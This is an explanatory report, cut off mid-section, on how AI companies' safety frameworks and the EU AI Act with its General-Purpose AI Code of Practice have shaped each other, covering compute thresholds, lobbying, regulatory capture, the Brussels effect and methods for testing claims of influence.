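# How AI Company Practices and the EU AI Act Have Shaped Each Other

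## What are the EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and companies' safety frameworks?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One part covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a Code of Practice that details how the developers of these models can meet their legal duties.

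Several of those developers had already published safety policies, and the Code resembles them. The same companies lobbied over the Act and the Code, and later revised their policies with the new law in mind. The companies and the EU rules may therefore have influenced each other.

### A law designed around uses

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 as a form of product safety law. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, and the final Act keeps that structure, with four levels of risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring. At the next level, high-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management and documentation. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Chatbots and image generators carry lighter duties, mainly to tell people they are dealing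 with a machine or its output. Most other systems face no new obligations.

The law gives different duties to providers, which develop a model or system and place it on the EU market, and deployers, which use an AI system in their own work. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

This scheme works only if someone can say what a system is for. A large language model has no single purpose, since the same model can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants, and only the last is a high-risk use. Placing all the duties on the firm that builds the ranking tool is a problem because another company trained the model, so the firm often cannot describe the training data or test results. But placing them on the model's developer would make it answer for uses it did not choose and may not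 know about.

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the EU's two lawmaking bodies disagreed about how to regulate these models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems through a later Commission act. The European Parliament wanted separate duties for what it called foundation models. After much lobbying by AI companies, the two bodies reached a deal in December 2023 that gave general-purpose models their own chapter, with duties that apply whatever the model's eventual use.

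### The duties of model providers

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

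The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which is hard to measure. The European Commission therefore adopted a rough test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Some models that fail this test still qualify, while a model that can only transcribe speech does not, even if its training took ten times that much computation. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

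Stricter duties attach to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable models. The legal definition covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on one model. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
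- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the EU;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article does not specify which dangerous abilities to test for, how to run the tests, or how much risk a provider may accept before it has to withhold a model. Someone had to supply that detail, and in 2024 much of what had been written about it came from AI companies.

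### The compute threshold

Article 51 applies the stricter regime to models with "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to establish in advance, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

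Providers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb that the European Commission included in its guidelines for large language models of the standard dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model reads in training). The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

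Take a model with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, the approximate dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three and a half times the threshold, so the presumption applies. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data would take about 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, and an error of that size would not change either result.

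A provider can instead estimate training compute from its hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained using 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, its training compute comes to about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

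The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and the computation a provider uses to generate private synthetic training data, even data it later discards. It excludes safety evaluations and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one. A small model can therefore gain considerable ability from a larger one without the larger model's training compute counting toward its total.

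Meeting the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the same notification that the model lacks the capabilities in question. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply from when the model met the threshold.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026.

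### The Code of Practice and its legal status

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the writing of codes of practice, which are meant to supply the detail missing from the Act. The office can invite model providers to take part, and civil society, academics and other companies may support the work. The legal deadline for the first code was 2 May 2025. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds of consultation and finished about ten weeks late.

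The Code of Practice has three chapters, available on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers. The much longer chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories to that chapter commit to writing a safety and security framework, sorting risks into measurable tiers, and going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

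Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply either way. Following the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance with those duties. It is not conclusive evidence, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law. A harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request, would have a stronger effect because a company that followed it would be legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models when the Code came out, and the Act treats codes as a stopgap until one exists.

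Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission has promised to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. It also has to show by other means how it complies, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with those in the Code, so the Code affects non-signatories too.

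The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code by a legal act and so give it "general validity" across the EU, though it was never entirely clear what this would mean for companies that had not signed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, removed that option. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. It can still issue binding common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

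In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list. It said in July 2025 that it would not sign, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

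### Companies' own safety frameworks

AI companies were publishing safety documents before any law required it. The oldest type is the model card, a short report that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in a paper presented in 2019. OpenAI and others later expanded the idea into the system card, which also covers safety tests and safeguards. The GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and described how outside experts had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

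A system card describes one model at its release, while a voluntary safety framework is a standing policy for future models. In it, the company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first from a major developer, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's structure was based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, with "AI Safety Levels" that set stricter precautions for more dangerous models. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published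 in May 2024, defined "Critical Capability Levels" but did not yet specify which safeguards each level would trigger.

The AI Act, its Code of Practice and companies' safety frameworks all centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy, for example, required specified protections before release if a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025, after testing Claude Opus 4, the company concluded that it could no longer rule this out. It had not shown that the model had passed the threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included automatic filters that block dangerous answers on weapons, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

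Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's first safety frameworks used compute differently from the Act. They called for new tests when training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind), and the safeguards depended on the test results. Under Article 51 of the Act, passing a fixed amount of compute is normally enough to bring a model under the stricter regime.

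Companies developed their safety frameworks with outside help and under pressure from governments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and report publicly on their abilities and limits. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

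Meta and xAI signed the Seoul commitments, as did companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Only eight of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul also signed the full Code. The Seoul commitments carried no penalties, and a company could rewrite its own framework whenever it chose.

### Timeline

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, and have a model withdrawn from the market in serious cases, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The amendments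 of July 2026 did not change these dates. They did postpone the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

No company had a safety framework when the Commission first proposed the AI Act, so the Commission could not have copied from one. The three best-known frameworks were public by the time work on the Code began in September 2024, so its drafters could have copied from them.

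| Date | Law | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | No major developer has a safety framework |
| November 2022 | Council and Parliament are still working on their positions | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| September 2023 | Council and Parliament negotiate the final text | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a political agreement | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
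| May 2024 | Council gives its final approval | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Seoul signatories have six months left to publish frameworks |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Three drafts of the Code appear | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish frameworks or drafts around the February summit in France |
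| July 2025 | Commission publishes the Code and its guidelines | Companies begin to announce whether they will sign |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | Providers of new models must comply |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | Providers can face fines |

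## How can company practice and law shape each other, and what would prove it?

A law may resemble a company's safety policy because lawmakers borrowed from the company, because the company prepared for the law, or because both drew on the same earlier work. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how each influence could have occurred and looking for evidence that it did.

### From company practice to law

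Officials writing rules for a new technology save time by starting from an existing document, and AI companies wrote many of the early documents on dangerous model abilities. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats such templates as a form of agenda-setting. One expert interviewed for the paper thought that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues did not consider this harmful in itself, and noted that self-regulation can be beneficial.

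A published practice also shows what is feasible. Once one company tests before release whether its models could help with biological weapons, its competitors can hardly argue that such tests are impossible. But regulators may then settle for what companies already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because they would avoid new spending and their competitors would have to meet the same standard.

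Companies hold most of the technical information. They know how they trained a model and which tests it failed, and officials usually have to ask. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, although these have a stake in the outcome. Companies can also withhold information. One expert in the interview study gave the example of GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models.

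Companies also lobby in the ordinary way, through private meetings, events and trade associations. Another interviewee cited a count in which 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. Such counts measure access but don't show whether anyone changed a rule afterwards.

Finally, a company can threaten to leave a market or to reject a voluntary code. A code is of little use if the largest developers refuse to sign it, so its drafters have a reason to write one those developers will accept. The threat can work even if nobody carries it out or states it, which makes this route particularly hard to document. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice after it was published, too late to change that text.

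Wei and colleagues tried to establish which routes companies were using in the United States. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American: current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Three interviews were with people at EU organisations and one was with an expert in the UK. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

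| Mechanism | Meaning | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, events and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
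| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship, events and personal ties | 7 |

The numbers show how many interviews raised a mechanism as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was not random, and showing people a list probably affects what they mention. The study also covers only US policy and only harmful influence. It omits private threats as less relevant to the United States, so it offers little evidence about threats to leave the European market. The study is good evidence that informed people saw these mechanisms in use, but it doesn't reliably show which of them shaped an EU law.

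### From law to company practice

The law shapes company practice most simply through direct compliance. When a duty begins to apply, a company starts keeping documentation it had not kept before because it could otherwise be fined. The Code works less directly because signing it is voluntary. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes it as "choice architecture", an arrangement of incentives that nudges companies towards compliance.

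Companies also prepare for laws that do not yet apply. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of AI ethics staff at technology companies, found that "regulatory readiness" was the most effective argument for getting product teams to change their practices. Some companies had set up teams to document models or reduce bias in advertising because of existing or expected legislation. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Staff found it hard to get attention for problems that no current or likely law covered, so an expected law can also narrow what a company works on.

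The third possibility is that a company writes one global policy to meet the rules of its strictest market. This depends largely on the cost of running a separate European version, which is central to the theory of the Brussels effect.

### Capture, co-regulation and legal endogeneity

Regulatory capture is the best-known theory of how companies influence law, but people use the term loosely. In his classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler described established firms that welcome strict rules because the rules keep new competitors out. Later work also covered firms that weaken rules or their enforcement. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a rule that companies proposed is not capture if it serves the public interest, and neither is a harmful rule that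 they did not influence.

The definition is clear, but applying it requires agreement on what the public interest is. Interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation across 17 interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, while goals such as innovation, privacy and legal certainty had far less support. Most interviewees worried about rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The paper also warns that some accusations of capture come from companies that stand to benefit from them.

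Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, some published while the EU was negotiating the final text of the Act. The result depends heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles found by a systematic search. Two people labelled each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single mechanism until they had discussed it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, but their list is useful for knowing what to look for.

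Co-regulation, in which a public authority sets the goals and industry helps write the detailed rules, offers a more favourable account of the same contacts. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, the EU chose a similar approach for general-purpose models because very specific rules would have been obsolete before they applied, and vague ones would have left companies unsure what to do. On this view, we should expect to find company practice in the Code, because companies had the most experience with the tests.

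Large companies can dominate the committees that write technical standards for high-risk systems, as Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*. Industry practitioners help to make standards technically correct and usable. But the work is slow and specialised, and large multinationals can pay teams of experts to do it, while small firms, academics and civil society groups struggle to keep up. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's reliance on standards and codes leaves providers wide discretion and could weaken the constraints on them.

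Both theories can therefore explain a match between the Code and a company's framework. To decide between them, an observer would have to know whether the drafters had better options, who argued for those options, and why the drafters rejected them.

Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes how organisations can help shape the meaning of an ambiguous law that governs them, even without lobbying. American law, for example, banned employment discrimination without saying exactly what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Their managers and lawyers came to regard these as compliance, and eventually judges did too.

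In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when plaintiffs had little power and when judges had to rule on aspects of the organisation they could not observe.

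Parts of the AI Act fit this description well. One is the duty to evaluate models with "state of the art" methods, which the Act does not specify. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that the Act's legal uncertainty lets different groups negotiate what its abstract requirements mean. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a developer has a safety framework than whether its model is dangerous. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies Edelman's warning to AI, where policies and review boards could win deference while changing little in practice.

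The comparison calls for caution. The AI Office can demand access to a model, whereas a judge in a discrimination case relies on what the parties present. The Office's enforcement powers are also only months old, so there is no long series of decisions to check for growing deference. And *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book on the subject, argues that management-led compliance, based on a company's own interpretation of the law, is not always detrimental.

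### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) argued that the EU can set rules for much of the world through its market, without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of that article, sets out the conditions for this. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to regulate, and a willingness to enforce strict rules. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to its consumers, rather than something mobile like capital. Companies must gain more from a single standard than from following laxer rules elsewhere. This is most likely when their product or conduct is "non-divisible", meaning that separate versions would be illegal, technically impractical or too expensive.

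When companies apply an EU rule worldwide for these reasons, Bradford calls the result a de facto Brussels effect. Those companies may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rule on domestic competitors. If the governments agree, there is also a de jure effect.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the proposed AI Act three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of it. Much depended on whether selling two versions of a product would require "early forking", in which a developer changes a basic feature early on and then maintains two sets of technology in parallel. They expected a de facto effect for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more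 regional. They also thought that developers of foundation models might build them to EU requirements, even without rules for such models, so that customers' products would comply by default.

By the same reasoning, some duties in the final Act are more likely than others to change what a company does outside the EU. A company that trains one model for the whole world will probably also test it once for the whole world, so a European rule about testing before release could change what Americans receive. A published policy is much easier to split by region, because the company can write a compliance framework for the EU and leave its voluntary safety framework unchanged.

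Companies sometimes separate their European business. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes American firms that responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. It also reports signs, based on Thomson Reuters Foundation data, that the Brussels Effect may be returning.

*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 13 per cent had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 per cent referred to the Act, and 47 per cent of that group had their headquarters outside the EU. These percentages imply that roughly 200 companies cited the Act, fewer than 100 of them from outside the EU.

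Hajdari writes that these non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act also covers companies headquartered elsewhere if their systems are used in the EU. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this extraterritorial application from the other things people call a Brussels effect. An American company that cites the Act may only be complying with it in Europe. Evidence that the Act influences companies beyond its legal reach would be a change in what the company does for American customers.

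Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU will set the global standard for AI rules. Under what political scientists call experimentalist governance, several jurisdictions facing the same uncertain problem try different rules and selectively copy from one another, so the EU would both influence others and be influenced by them. Crum thinks this model fits the AI Act better because the Act is largely procedural and leaves much open, whereas a global standard ought to be clear. Crum based this forecast on the nature of the technology and the text of the Act, and considered it too early to measure the Act's effect abroad.

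Bradford's and Edelman's theories differ most on where the content of a rule comes from. Bradford argues that EU rules mainly express European preferences and that foreign companies adjust to them reluctantly, while Edelman argues that the regulated organisations supply part of the content. Both could be right about the Code. If its drafters took a measure from a Californian company's framework and other companies then adopted that measure worldwide, the EU would have spread a practice that a regulated company had started.

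### Five tests for a claim of influence

These theories describe how company practice and law could have shaped each other. Five tests help judge whether either one shaped the other in a particular case.

Timing is better at ruling out claims of influence than at proving them, because a cause has to come before its effect. The relevant date is when someone could first have known about the rule or practice. Companies prepare early, so a policy published a year before a legal duty applies may still be a response to it. The dates to check therefore include those of proposals, leaked drafts and political agreements. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in the same month that the EU reached its deal on the Act, but that timing alone is almost no evidence of influence either way.

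Shared wording, structure or numbers can be evidence that one document influenced another. An unusual phrase is stronger evidence than a common one such as "risk assessment", which appears in safety rules for all kinds of products. Even closely matching passages may both come from an earlier source. For example, the Code and a company's framework could both have taken a passage from the Seoul commitments of 2024 or from METR's work on responsible scaling policies.

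**A documented channel** is a record of how an idea got from one side to the other, such as a company's submission followed by a new draft, minutes of a meeting, or a list of changes that gives the AI Act as the reason. Such records are valuable, but a company may credit the law for a change it had already planned, to look cooperative. A missing record proves little, since most information about industry influence is not public.

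An **identifying feature** is a detail found in only one law or company's policy, so rival causes would not explain it. A rule requiring new tests after a fourfold increase in adjusted training compute, for example, would point to Anthropic's first framework, because Google DeepMind's used a sixfold increase. In the other direction, a company that began sorting dangers into "systemic risk tiers" would probably have taken the term from the Code. A general promise to publish a safety framework would be much weaker evidence, because California's frontier AI law could also explain it. The less likely the detail would be without the claimed influence, the stronger the evidence.

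A change is stronger evidence of influence when it is hard to make. Companies can easily rename a heading or add a reference to the Act, but they are less likely to delay a release or give up a profitable feature without pressure. *Minimum Viable Ethics* supports this distinction. It reports that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix was more likely to conflict with a product team's goals. One participant said that getting a fairness measure included was different from getting people to act on it. The test also applies to lawmakers, who find it harder to drop a requirement they have publicly defended than to adjust a definition. A hard change can still have another cause, such as a lawsuit or a scandal, so it needs support from the other tests.

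### A worked example with invented numbers

To test whether signing the Code changed companies' safety frameworks, a researcher could use a method called difference in differences, which compares the change in signatories' frameworks with the change in non-signatories' frameworks over the same period. Looking only at signatories before and after signing would be misleading, since all companies might have been improving their frameworks anyway, and so would comparing the two groups only afterwards, since the signatories might have started ahead.

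All the numbers in this example are invented. Six of ten companies sign the Code. A researcher picks 20 measures from it and counts how many appear in each company's published framework before the Code and again a year after it.

| Invented data | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six signatories | 8 | 14 | +6 |
| Four non-signatories | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The estimate is the signatories' change minus the non-signatories' change:

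(14 − 8) − (9 − 6) = 3

Signing appears to have added three measures on average. This estimate assumes that without the Code both groups would have changed by the same amount, so the signatories would have added three measures anyway, as the non-signatories did.

Ten companies are too few for a firm conclusion. Suppose the six signatories gained 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11 measures, and the four non-signatories gained 0, 1, 4 and 7. The signatories gained 3 more on average, but the difference falls to 2 without the company that gained 11. The researcher can also check how easily chance could produce the result by shuffling which companies are labelled non-signatories. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten, and 22 of them give a difference of 3 or more. A difference at least this large would therefore appear about one time in ten even if signing had no effect. Collecting more data would be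 hard because few companies develop models with systemic risk.

Other laws can also distort the comparison. A new American law that affected all ten companies equally would cancel out in the subtraction. But suppose it covers five of the six signatories and only one of the four non-signatories, and leads each company it covers to add three measures. The law would then raise the signatories' average by 2.5 and the non-signatories' by 0.75, which accounts for 1.75 of the apparent effect and leaves only 1.25 for the Code. A researcher with real data would not know how much to subtract, and several laws and voluntary commitments might overlap.

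The calculation also ignores differences between the groups. Companies choose whether to sign, and those already planning to expand their frameworks may find signing easiest. Some may have made changes while the Code was still in draft, so their "before" scores would already include part of its effect. The Act binds non-signatories too, so the estimate of 3 describes at best the effect of signing. The effect of the Act as a whole could be much larger.

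The researcher could improve the study by counting only identifying features, which are measures found in the Code but in no other law or commitment. The American law would then no longer explain the gap. There would still be few companies, so it would also make sense to read each company's successive frameworks and check when each measure appeared and what reason the company gave.

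## How did AI companies influence the Act's text before it was adopted?

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because the Commission did not think they were necessary. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes Council minutes in which the Commission explained that a definition was unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". By December 2023 the Act had a chapter on these models. AI companies lobbied over most of the drafts in between, and freedom of information requests have made some of their submissions public.

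### General-purpose systems enter the draft

The Council's presidency passes to a different government every six months, and the government holding it writes the compromise texts. Slovenia's text of November 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems only to exclude them, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. France reversed this in May 2022. Its draft, described in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, defined such systems, including open-source ones, and gave their providers some of the duties for high-risk systems. Providers would check their own compliance. Minutes from that month show that some governments welcomed the idea and others wanted these systems left out of the law.

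In April 2022 Google vice-president Marian Croak called for a clearer division of responsibility between those who build AI and those who apply it. She was speaking alongside Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, at a Politico event that Google sponsored. In July Google argued in a paper to the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that developers would find some of the requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". That autumn, Schyns reports, Microsoft told the Czech presidency in an open letter that the Act needed no specific section on these systems. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, made a similar objection.

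Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on whoever applied a model to a risky use, arguing that this firm knows its customers and can test the product where it will be used. Placing the duties there would have spared the two companies most of the cost of compliance. But the Commission had used the same reasoning in 2021, so the argument's appearance in a later draft is poor evidence that a company put it there.

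The Council of the European Union agreed its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adapted them in a further legal act, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. In a report from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns called the prospect of delay "a win for Big Tech".

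The companies had asked for no duties at all but got a postponement instead. The Council's stated reason for the delay was that a later act would leave member states with the final say. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also attributes the delay to disagreement among governments. The lobbying may have deepened that disagreement, but the minutes do not show that it did.

### Would duties on downstream firms have been enough?

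Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study where safety rules should fall. Their model has a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use. The regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both firms, which then agree how to share revenue. The developer brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and the specialist can raise it to a final level β₁. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to final safety and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

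Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Without regulation, an extra unit of safety brings each firm 0.5 in revenue, so each adds safety until the marginal cost reaches 0.5. Each firm reaches that point after adding 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5.

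Now the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist still earns a little, so it stays in business and does the minimum. Final safety falls to 0.49, which is lower than it would be without any rule.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
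|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect because the developer prefers to keep investing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the specialist will lower safety. They found the same pattern when they added performance as a second feature and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer.

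Regulating both firms can make both better off, as the last row shows. Each would gain if the other invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a legal requirement.

The result is evidence against placing weak duties only on downstream firms, but not against placing strict ones on them, because a minimum at or above the level firms would choose without regulation cannot backfire. Google and Microsoft could reply that the Act's high-risk requirements were strict, and the model can't be used to check whether they were.

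The model also assumes that everyone can observe safety, that firms obey the rules, and that customers pay more for safer products. If customers paid nothing for safety, the developer would not invest in it without regulation, so a weak rule would have no voluntary investment to displace. The model leaves out rival developers and malicious users. It also assumes that the specialist can always fix what the developer neglected, at a cost, whereas a real firm building on a closed AI model may be unable to inspect the fault. This assumption makes the case for downstream duties look stronger than it is.

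The paper offers evidence only of a motive for lobbying, because rules that apply to specialists alone often leave the developer richer, as they do here. It was published after the Act became law and does not examine any company's conduct.

### OpenAI's white paper

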